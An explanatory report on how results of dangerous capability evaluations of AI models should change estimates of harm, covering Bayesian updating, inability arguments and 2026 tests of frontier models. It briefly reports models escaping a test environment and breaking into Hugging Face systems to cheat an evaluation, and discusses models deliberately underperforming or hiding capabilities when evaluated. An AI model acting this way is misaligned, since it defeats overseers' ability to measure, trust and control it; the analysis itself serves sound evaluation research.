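# How much dangerous capability evaluation results should move estimates of AI risk

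## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure, and what else must be true before harm occurs?

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help cause serious harm. AI developers, government institutes and independent companies run them on the most advanced models, often before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body whose members build such models, lists the main areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Evaluators cannot safely test a model by having it help release a pathogen, so they use safer tasks and infer the danger from the scores.

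*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so a high score alone does not make a capability dangerous.

### Four kinds of evaluation

Some evaluations are question benchmarks, which work like exams. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory virology that focuses on experiments that have gone wrong. When SecureBio gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52%, higher than any of the human specialists who had taken it. SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that a later model did better than every specialist on all four of its question sets. Such benchmarks become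 less useful as models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI systems have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, and a test can't be used to compare new models once they all get nearly everything right.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4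 hours and cost $168. Agent tasks can also show the limits of a model's ability. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "elite".

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful output or behaviour out of a model, usually without a fixed list of questions. Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and long laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The model mostly redirected dangerous questions towards safer topics, though harmless-sounding framing sometimes weakened its refusals. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that such exercises end as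 soon as harmful text appears, and that testers rarely check what the same person could have found with a search engine.

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave them five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core of the work, compared with five of the 76 without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based tasks, reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over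 17%. Access to AI can therefore greatly improve novices' answers to questions while giving them little or no visible help in the laboratory.

For all of these tests, as in medicine, a positive result means that the model showed the dangerous capability, and a negative result means that it did not show it in the test. "Pass" and "fail" can be confusing because GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy, for example, is a pass if the test is treated as an exam but a fail if it is treated as a safety check.

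The result of an evaluation depends on which version of the model is tested. SecureBio asked two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that slip past the screening tools DNA suppliers use. The version intended for release refused. A version that lacked the trained refusals found a method that worked on the large majority of attempts, though it would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. The refusal was evidence about the safeguards, but very little evidence about what the model could do.

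### From capability to harm

Suppose the result is positive and correct. Before anyone comes to harm through misuse of the model, six more things have to be true.

1. Somebody intends the harm. Intent is hard to read from outside. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the developer Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support" weapons work, a phrase that leaves their purpose open.
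2. That person has access to the model. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a limited set of trusted organisations. Such limits buy time more than they close the door: on cyber tasks, AISI found recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly level with closed models released four to seven months earlier.
3. The safeguards fail. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy. On a SecureBio test of safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, where the best models refuse over 90%.
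4. The person has, or can get, the materials and skills that the model does not supply. CSIS gives the examples of biological materials for a pathogen, centrifuges and fissile material for a nuclear weapon, and a trusted audience for propaganda.
5. The attempt succeeds. Nobody was defending the Zero Energy network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real attacker may meet a security team.
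6. The damage spreads. One infected person or one compromised company is a much smaller event than an epidemic or a failure across a whole sector.

Harm occurs only if all of these conditions hold, so its probability can be far lower than that of any one condition. For illustration, if each of the six had a 50% chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of harm would be 1 in 64. Researchers who build numerical models of this chain try to estimate the probability of each condition separately. The AI model can also change these probabilities. For instance, better troubleshooting advice lowers the skill the user needs and raises the chance that the attempt works.

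Researchers disagree about how much protection the fourth condition gives. Biosecurity specialists often take comfort from "tacit knowledge", the know-how that comes from hands-on practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Hardly anyone finished in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but this could reflect bad advice from the models rather than a lack of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. To the extent that bad advice was the obstacle, better models remove it, and their analysis shows the advice growing more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

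Attacks on computer systems can require far fewer steps before harm occurs, and may not require a malicious person. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This didn't require an outsider to gain access to the models or get past a refusal, and it didn't require a laboratory.

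What else is needed before harm occurs depends on the actor. CSIS explains this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The ladder represents what the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and a distribution network. Nearly every actor already has some rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones but not others. A novice may start with a couple of rungs, a trained virologist with a laboratory many more, and a state weapons programme nearly all of them.

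A model that gives a novice too little help to cause harm can still give an expert enough. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. This required specialists, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so the approach is of little use to an amateur but potentially very useful to a well-equipped laboratory. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's refusal to give practical detail probably limits what novices gain, but that its high-level guidance may still help experienced people. A negative result from a trial with novices is therefore weak evidence about experts.

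### Added risk and baseline risk

Writers on AI risk often call a dangerous capability "necessary but not sufficient" for harm. It is not sufficient because it leads to harm only when the other steps in the chain are also in place. It is necessary only for the harm that AI adds by the route in question, since people made biological weapons and broke into computer networks long before AI could help them.

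The total risk of a given catastrophe thus has two parts. Baseline risk is the probability that it happens without the model's help, and added risk is the increase due to the model. In an invented example, the baseline is 1% a year, and a model with the dangerous capability would raise the total to 2%. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability should put the total at 1.5%. If a perfectly reliable test then comes back negative, the estimate falls to 1% but no lower, because the people who could do the harm without the model still can. If the test comes back positive, the estimate rises to 2%, which is double the baseline, but the catastrophe remains unlikely.

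A negative result can therefore set an upper limit on the risk a model adds, but it does not change the baseline risk that exists without the model. A sentence such as "the model does not pose a serious biological risk" is a claim about added risk, even if the writer does not say so.

The baseline depends on which existing tools the evaluator counts. Vaccaro and colleagues measure against open documents, search engines and ordinary software, while CSIS measures against the tools the actor already has. Those tools now include last year's AI models. If an evaluator counts them, each new model may seem to add little, even as the baseline rises each year. AI can also lower the baseline by helping defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that would otherwise have taken days.

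### Who uses the results

Developers are the first to use evaluation results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that tie these results to decisions about building and releasing models. Most of these decisions depend on a capability threshold, which is a level of capability, set in advance, at which the developer promises further safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

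Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to set a threshold like this. The evaluator starts from the decision to be made, works out who might do what to whom, picks the capabilities that would make a critical difference to such an attacker, and then sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. They want experts to debate that level while designing the test, so that it is settled before the score is known.

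Governments also run their own tests. AISI, founded in 2023, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities and found it behind the leading closed American models. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away. Policy makers and regulators may also use evaluations to decide whether a model needs tighter access controls.

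Errors in either direction can cause problems for all of these users. Gekker and colleagues point out that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a decision with serious consequences, while one that is too strict holds back useful models and erodes the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears. Weighing these two risks requires some idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which a score of 52% on a virology exam doesn't provide.

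Developers already treat the two kinds of result differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a finding that the model lacks a skill experts regard as a bottleneck can be enough to judge the risk acceptably low, whereas a finding that it has the skill leads to safeguards or more tests. In August 2026, however, OpenAI stepped up work on safeguards for its forthcoming Astra model before establishing that the model had reached the Critical level, because early evaluations meant that the company "cannot rule out" that level.

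A positive result looks like stronger evidence about capability than a negative one. A model that breaks into a hardened network in twelve runs out of twelve can plainly do that kind of thing, while a model that never gets in may only have lacked time, tools or a good prompt. But a negative result would be more informative about harm if it could be trusted, because it would rule out all the added risk by that route, whereas a positive result leaves six other conditions for harm unsettled. How far either result should move an estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it.

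## How does one test result change a probability of harm?

Bayes' rule is a short formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9. The rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

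*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) gives a medical example. A doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of obstructive airway disease, then learns that the patient has smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for over 40 years. In the study the paper uses, 28.4% of people with the disease had smoked that much, compared with 1.4% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.11 by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 2.27, or a probability of 69%.

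The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability, so a ratio of 20 doesn't turn 10% into 200%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. As a rule of thumb, Deeks and Altman treat ratios above 10 as strong evidence for a diagnosis and ratios below 0.1 as strong evidence against it.

### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

To find the likelihood ratio of an evaluation result, an evaluator needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the model has the capability. The false-positive rate is the probability of a positive result when the model lacks it. Then:

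- likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate
- likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose an evaluation has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and a negative result has a ratio of 0.21. If evaluators run it on 200 models, half of which have the capability, they get positive results for 80 of the 100 capable models and 5 of the 100 others. A model with a positive result therefore has a 94% chance of being capable (80 out of 85). Of the 115 negative results, 20 come from capable models that the test missed, so a model with a negative result still has a 17% chance of being capable.

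Evaluators often publish only one of the two probabilities needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares imaginary red-team campaigns that all have a 90% chance of drawing harmful output from a dangerous model. If a campaign has only a 10% chance of drawing harmful output from an acceptable model, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is strong evidence of safety. If that chance is 85%, finding none has a ratio of 0.67, and finding some has a ratio of 1.06, which is almost no evidence. A reader who sees only the 90% figure cannot tell which kind of campaign was run.

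Measuring a test's sensitivity requires a positive control, a model that definitely has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The false-positive rate is even harder to estimate. It is how often the test gives a positive result on acceptable models.

People who disagree about the prior can still agree about the likelihood ratio. If a sceptic starts at 10% and a pessimist at 90%, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the sceptic's estimate to 64% and the pessimist's to 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes a school of statisticians, the likelihoodists, who think scientific reports should give likelihood ratios and leave out priors, since priors are personal. That would be a good policy for evaluation reports, but anyone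 deciding whether to release a model needs a probability, which requires a prior.

### From the capability to the harm

The calculation so far gives the probability that the model has the capability, while developers and governments want the probability of harm. Let C mean that the model has the capability and H mean that added harm occurs, leaving baseline risk aside. If the capability is necessary for this harm, then H never happens without C, so the probability that both are true is simply P(H). The probability of H given C is the probability of both divided by the probability of C. Therefore:

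**P(H given C) = P(H) ÷ P(C)**

A positive result can therefore multiply the risk by at most 1/P(C), however reliable the test is. A perfectly reliable negative result reduces the risk to zero.

Suppose an evaluator puts the probability of harm, P(H), at 1% and the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, P(C), at 50%. If harm requires the capability, a positive result on a perfect test raises the estimate of P(H) to 2%, and a negative result lowers it to 0%. The positive result only doubles the estimate because the original 1% already included a 50% chance that the model was capable. The other conditions for harm are still uncertain.

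A positive result on the imperfect test (80% sensitivity, 5% false positives) raises the probability of the capability to 94%, and a negative result lowers it to 17%. Multiplying each by the 2% risk of harm from a capable model gives a risk of about 1.9% after a positive result and 0.35% after a negative one.

This last step assumes that the result bears on harm only through the capability. In other words, if the evaluator already knew for certain whether the model was capable, the test result would give no further information about whether harm will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general method, Jeffrey conditioning, which suits evidence that changes the probability of something without making it certain. If q is the new probability of the capability, then:

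new P(H) = q × P(H given C) + (1 − q) × P(H given not C)

When the capability is strictly necessary, the second term is zero.

The ratio of 16 compares capable models with incapable ones, so applying it directly to the odds of harm is a mistake. It would turn 1% into 14%, seven times the maximum of 2%. Most capable models never cause the harm, so a positive result is common even when no harm will follow. In this example, the probability of a positive result is 80% if harm will follow and 42% if it won't, which gives a likelihood ratio for harm of only 1.9.

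### Expected results and surprising ones

The effect of a result on the estimate also depends on how probable the capability seemed beforehand. If the evaluator was already 95% sure that the model was capable, a positive result from a perfect test raises the estimated risk from 1% to only 1.05%, while a negative result still lowers it to zero. The table keeps the prior risk at 1% and varies the prior probability of the capability.

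| Prior probability of the capability | Perfect test: positive | Perfect test: negative | Imperfect test: positive | Imperfect test: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 2% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| 95% | 1.05% | 0% | 1.05% | 0.84% |

The same principle holds in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, the chest pain would be much better evidence of a heart attack, because it is much less common than shortness of breath.

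Positive results therefore tend to change estimates less as models improve. When SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than every specialist on its virology questions, GPT-5.5 had already done so on one set of them. An evaluator who expected the newer model to do at least as well had little reason to raise an estimate of risk. The Zero Energy result gave more reason to raise it to anyone who had doubted that a model could break into a hardened network, since GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The risk can still be large when an update is small, because the evaluator may have already accounted for the danger.

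The imperfect test does much worse than the perfect one in the bottom right corner of the table, where a negative result that almost nobody expected lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.84%. Out of 100 tests where a positive result was this strongly expected, about 19 would come back negative because the test missed a real capability, and about 5 because the model truly lacked it, so the most likely explanation for a negative result is a fault in the testing. If the test had a sensitivity of 99%, the same result would lower the risk to 0.18%.

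False positives cause the opposite problem in the top row. When only 5% of models have the capability, slightly more than half of the positive results are false, so the risk rises to 9.1% instead of 20%.

### Nobody can expect to be reassured

Before running the imperfect test on a model with an even chance of being capable, the evaluator should expect a positive result 42.5% of the time and a negative result 57.5% of the time. Weighting the two possible estimates by these probabilities gives back the prior:

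42.5% × 1.88% + 57.5% × 0.35% = 1%

The possible estimates after a test, weighted by the probability of each result, always average to the original probability of harm, P(H). This is because any harm must follow either a positive result or a negative one, and the probabilities of those two cases add up to P(H). Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that somebody who expects a test to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

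A developer may still be nearly certain that a test will come back negative. In the top row of the table, a perfect test has a 95% chance of lowering the estimated risk by one percentage point, balanced by a 5% chance of raising it by 19 points. A developer who commissions the test as a formality has to be ready for the 19-point increase.

Drawing the same conclusion from every result also breaks the rule. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch. They also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Someone reasons the same way if they take a positive result as proof that a model is dangerous and a negative result as proof that it is just as dangerous but hiding it. It is equally wrong to find negative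 results reassuring while dismissing every positive result as the product of an unrealistic test.

Testing is useful even though the average never moves, because it tends to bring estimates closer to the truth. The average stays put because the evaluator can't know in advance which way that is. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a statistics blog, gives an example with two rival hypotheses that start at 50% each. A hypothesis's expected probability after the data come in is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. With the imperfect test, an evaluator who starts at 50% will end up on average at 79% if the model has the capability and at 21% if it lacks it.

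### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

People often answer a negative result with the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Its best-known statistical defence is a 1995 paper of the same name by Altman and Bland. One of the paper's examples is a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. Even if the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount, the trial had only a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The investigators found none and concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

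By the usual convention, a trial has a 5% chance of a significant result even when there is no difference. This trial had the same 5% chance if there was a difference. A negative result was therefore 95% probable in both cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the trial provided no evidence on the question.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, tells biologists that an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it. Likelihood ratios can do both, and Halsey recommends them as one way to look for evidence that an effect is absent.

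However, the maxim is false as a general rule, as Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. Suppose that bear tracks are more likely to appear in the snow around a cabin if a bear has visited than if it hasn't. Then a lack of tracks is less likely if a bear has visited, so anyone who looks and finds none should lower their estimate of the probability that a bear visited. The same reasoning applies to any evaluation that is more likely to give a positive result for a capable model than for an incapable one.

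Stephens also describes cases where the maxim holds, such as when nobody looked, or when the search would have had the same result either way. For example, a friend staying at the cabin might always cover up bear tracks. Trained refusals can similarly hide whether a model has a capability, as they did when the release version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused SecureBio's sequence-design task.

Stephens's argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. A test with a sensitivity of 6% and a false-positive rate of 5% meets the condition, but its negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so the result is technically evidence of absence but barely lowers the probability.

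In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that a failed search is evidence of absence only when the searchers had a high chance of finding something. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find traces of any particular event, yet they reason from missing traces. Brewer defends this because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Under Bayes' rule, a failed search is evidence against a hypothesis if a find would be more probable were the hypothesis true than were it false, even if a find was unlikely either way. The practical advice carries over well to capability evaluations, where a surprising negative result is a reason to check whether the tools, prompts and scoring worked.

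The maxim is also a useful warning about public safety. In August 1995, Altman and Bland asked whether a lack of clear evidence justifies doing nothing when public health is at stake. One of their examples was the possible transmission of "mad cow disease" from cattle. Seven months later, the British government announced that the disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people.

### Where the asymmetry fails

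A negative result can change an estimate of harm by a larger factor than a positive one, but only if the test is sensitive enough. Suppose the sensitivity of the imperfect test falls from 80% to 30%, perhaps because the evaluators used poor prompts or gave the model too little time. With an even chance of the capability, a positive result still raises the risk from 1% to 1.7%, but a negative one lowers it only to 0.85%. For this false-positive rate and prior, a positive result changes the risk by the larger factor when sensitivity is below 65%. The smoking example shows the same pattern. Most people with airway disease had not smoked the 40-year amount, so learning that a patient smoked less than that lowers the probability of disease only from 10% to about 7.5%.

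The arithmetic also changes when a result gives information about other links in the chain. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on Zero Energy were cheap and needed no human help, which reduces the skill and money an attacker needs. A result like this can multiply the risk by more than 1/P(C), but not by more than 1 divided by the probability of getting that result. For the imperfect test, that limit is 2.35 instead of 2.

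Suppose a developer responds to every positive result by adding safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the risk. The risk after a positive result is then 0.19%, lower than the 0.35% after a negative result, which leads to no new safeguards. The averaging rule still holds if the evaluator takes the developer's plan into account from the start, which makes the prior 0.28% instead of 1%. A firm commitment to act on the results can therefore reduce the risk, but the evaluator still cannot expect the result itself to lower the estimate on average.

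A negative result can raise the probability of harm if the model may have underperformed on purpose, which Kaur notes models can do when they detect that they are being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator gives a 45% chance that a model has the capability and shows it, a 5% chance that it has the capability and hides it, and a 50% chance that it lacks it. Suppose also that the chance of harm is 2% if the model shows the capability, 30% if it hides it, and zero if it lacks it. The risk is higher for a model that hides the capability because it may be working against its developers. The total risk is then 2.4%. If the test detects every capable model except those that hide, a negative result cuts the probability of the capability from 50% to 9% but raises the risk of harm to 2.7%. A positive result would lower the risk to 2%, so this reasoning doesn't repeat the mistake of Spee's accusers.

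Finally, the tested capability may not be strictly necessary for harm. Suppose the risk is 1.6% if the model has the capability and 0.4% if it lacks it, because a weaker skill is sometimes enough. If the model is equally likely to have or lack the capability, the overall risk is still 1%, but even a negative result from a perfect test now leaves a risk of 0.4%. The limit on positive results still applies, because the probability that the model is capable and harm occurs cannot exceed the probability of harm. Some risk is likely to remain after a negative result if evaluators test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, because an expert attacker may need its help with only one step.

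## When does a model's failure on a test show that it cannot help cause the harm?

Developers often argue that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do something the harm requires. Joshua Clymer and colleagues named this the inability argument in 2024. Applied to biology, it might go like this:

1. Any model that could coach a novice through making a virus could also spot the mistakes in a written laboratory protocol.
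2. The evaluators tested the model well enough that it would have spotted the mistakes if it could.
3. It didn't spot them.
4. So it can't coach a novice through making a virus.

The protocol exercise is a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that evaluators use in place of the dangerous one. If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. To conclude that the model adds no biological risk, a developer must also assume that it couldn't help in any other way.

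### How each premise can be false

Evaluators usually support the first premise by choosing a proxy that is easier than the real task. But a task that is easier for people may not be easier for a model, which has a different mix of strengths. The premise needs a proxy that tests an ability the dangerous task can't be done without. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out in *Declare and Justify* that a proxy gives little assurance if there is another way to complete the dangerous task. Suppose evaluators find that a model can't discover unknown flaws in software. An attacker could still use it to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

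The second premise is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance. Evaluators can support it by testing a version without trained refusals, training the model further on the task, and giving it good tools and plenty of time. They don't always do so. When the start-up FutureHouse compared models with doctoral-level biologists at fixing protocols, the models did much worse, but only the biologists could use tools. A model can also learn during use. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that a model that narrowly fails every component of a task might pick up the missing skill from material in the conversation.

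The third premise requires someone to decide what counts as a negative result. If a model solves a task once in twenty attempts, that doesn't show it is incapable. Recording errors matter too. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, citing a survey about how people inside the company used them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

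The assumption about other routes is the hardest to check, because nobody can list the routes they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify it for misuse, if their evaluators can find every route an attacker could find. They consider it much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, which may notice routes that people miss.

These doubts can be included in the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a dangerous model could do the proxy task, and a 90% chance that the evaluators would bring out that ability. The test's sensitivity is then 81%, almost the same as the imperfect test described earlier, so a negative result cuts a 1% risk of harm to 0.33%. Now suppose that a fifth of the original risk came from routes that nobody tested, and that the result gives no information about them. The risk then falls only to 0.47%, and even a perfect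 test could not bring it below 0.2%.

### Why easy tests reassure, and for how long

Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes about biological risk, observed in 2024 that a model is probably safe if it can't do the task in a dangerous capability test, but that people still disagree about whether a model that can do it is dangerous.

Righetti's example was a series of biology tests. AISI had found that leading models answered hard questions as well as doctoral students who spent an hour on each one and could look things up. A sceptic could reply that laboratory work takes more than knowledge, so evaluators might test whether models can fix faulty protocols. If they can, the sceptic may say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. A study of novices in a laboratory would meet that objection, but critics could still say that its tasks were too easy or its participants too skilled. Each positive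 result led only to a harder test, although a negative result at any stage would have been a reason to release the model.

Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify costly precautions. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that much of this has come true on written questions. Righetti wanted evaluators to work backwards from a test whose positive result would persuade people to act. The template was a randomised trial that would give each novice $50,000, three months and a garage-style laboratory to try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Participants would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' identity checks themselves. Half would have AI mentors and half would have only the internet.

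A model's failure on a hard test is less reassuring than its failure on an easy one. The table compares two hypothetical tests, again starting from a 1% risk of harm and a 50% chance that the model has the capability. Nearly every dangerous model can do the easy task, but so can most harmless ones. The hard task resembles what causing the harm would involve, so few harmless models can do it, but some dangerous models also fail it when tested.

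| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Chance of a negative result | Risk after a negative result | Risk after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 20.5% | 0.05% | 1.25% |
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 69% | 0.58% | 1.94% |

Failing an easy test almost rules out the risk, but fewer models fail it as ordinary models improve. Once every new model passes, developers have to rely on harder tests, where failure is weaker evidence of safety. The argument that a model cannot help cause the harm can therefore weaken well before the model becomes dangerous.

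Hard tests also take a long time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came closer to Righetti's proposal than any written exam could, but developers had released better models by the time its results appeared.

### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a system once can do at least that, but they say nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have reached a model's best performance. In one case they cite, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tooling, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

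Righetti was mostly concerned with the step from the proxy task to the harm, whereas Barnett and Thiergart were mostly concerned with the step from the test to the model's ability. Their conclusions may therefore look opposed, since Righetti found negative results reassuring and positive ones inconclusive. A positive result shows that the model can do the proxy task, but leaves open whether it can do the real one. A negative result would show that the model can't do the real task if testers could be sure that it can't do the proxy.

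Barnett and Thiergart are right that no finite set of tests proves an upper bound on a model's capabilities. But the strength of a negative result as evidence depends on the test's sensitivity, so their further claim that a negative result alone isn't strong evidence that a capability is absent is too sweeping. Their objection does mean that developers have to justify believing that the sensitivity is high. Their paper, *Declare and Justify*, proposes that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts, and that development should stop if the experts find the defence inadequate.

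A developer can reply that the decision at hand doesn't require a proof. To decide whether to offer a model to paying customers for the next few months, the developer needs to know what those customers could get out of it in that time, and the model's ultimate limit may not matter. Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this for misuse. They write that evaluators can, in principle, assess an existing model if they are better than attackers at drawing out its capabilities. Evaluators can get that advantage by using versions without safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access.

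Evaluators can't always get more out of a model than attackers can. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the developer publishes them, attackers can do everything the evaluators did. A state's intelligence service may be better than the evaluators at drawing out the model's abilities. If the worry is that the model itself will act against its developers, the comparison with human attackers doesn't apply, because the model might use abilities that testers failed to draw out or that it hid on purpose. Relying on a failed test is most reasonable when the model is closed, the attacker is an amateur and the developer can reverse its decision.

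### How the argument stands in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one more capable than any it had released. Anthropic's first claim about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

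METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

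Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out passages, but it did neither. The review is therefore better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about what the models can do. METR had also relied partly on a model's limited capabilities in October 2025, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low.

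METR's own tests of Anthropic's models show how hard the argument has become to support. Both organisations track the danger that a model could take over AI research and speed it up faster than people can oversee. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research, and because the results fitted the trend from earlier models.

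By September, METR was relying mainly on such trends and on what Anthropic told it about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and METR added a few tests. METR's conclusion was still about what the model could not do, but the evidence now came largely from the company being assessed.

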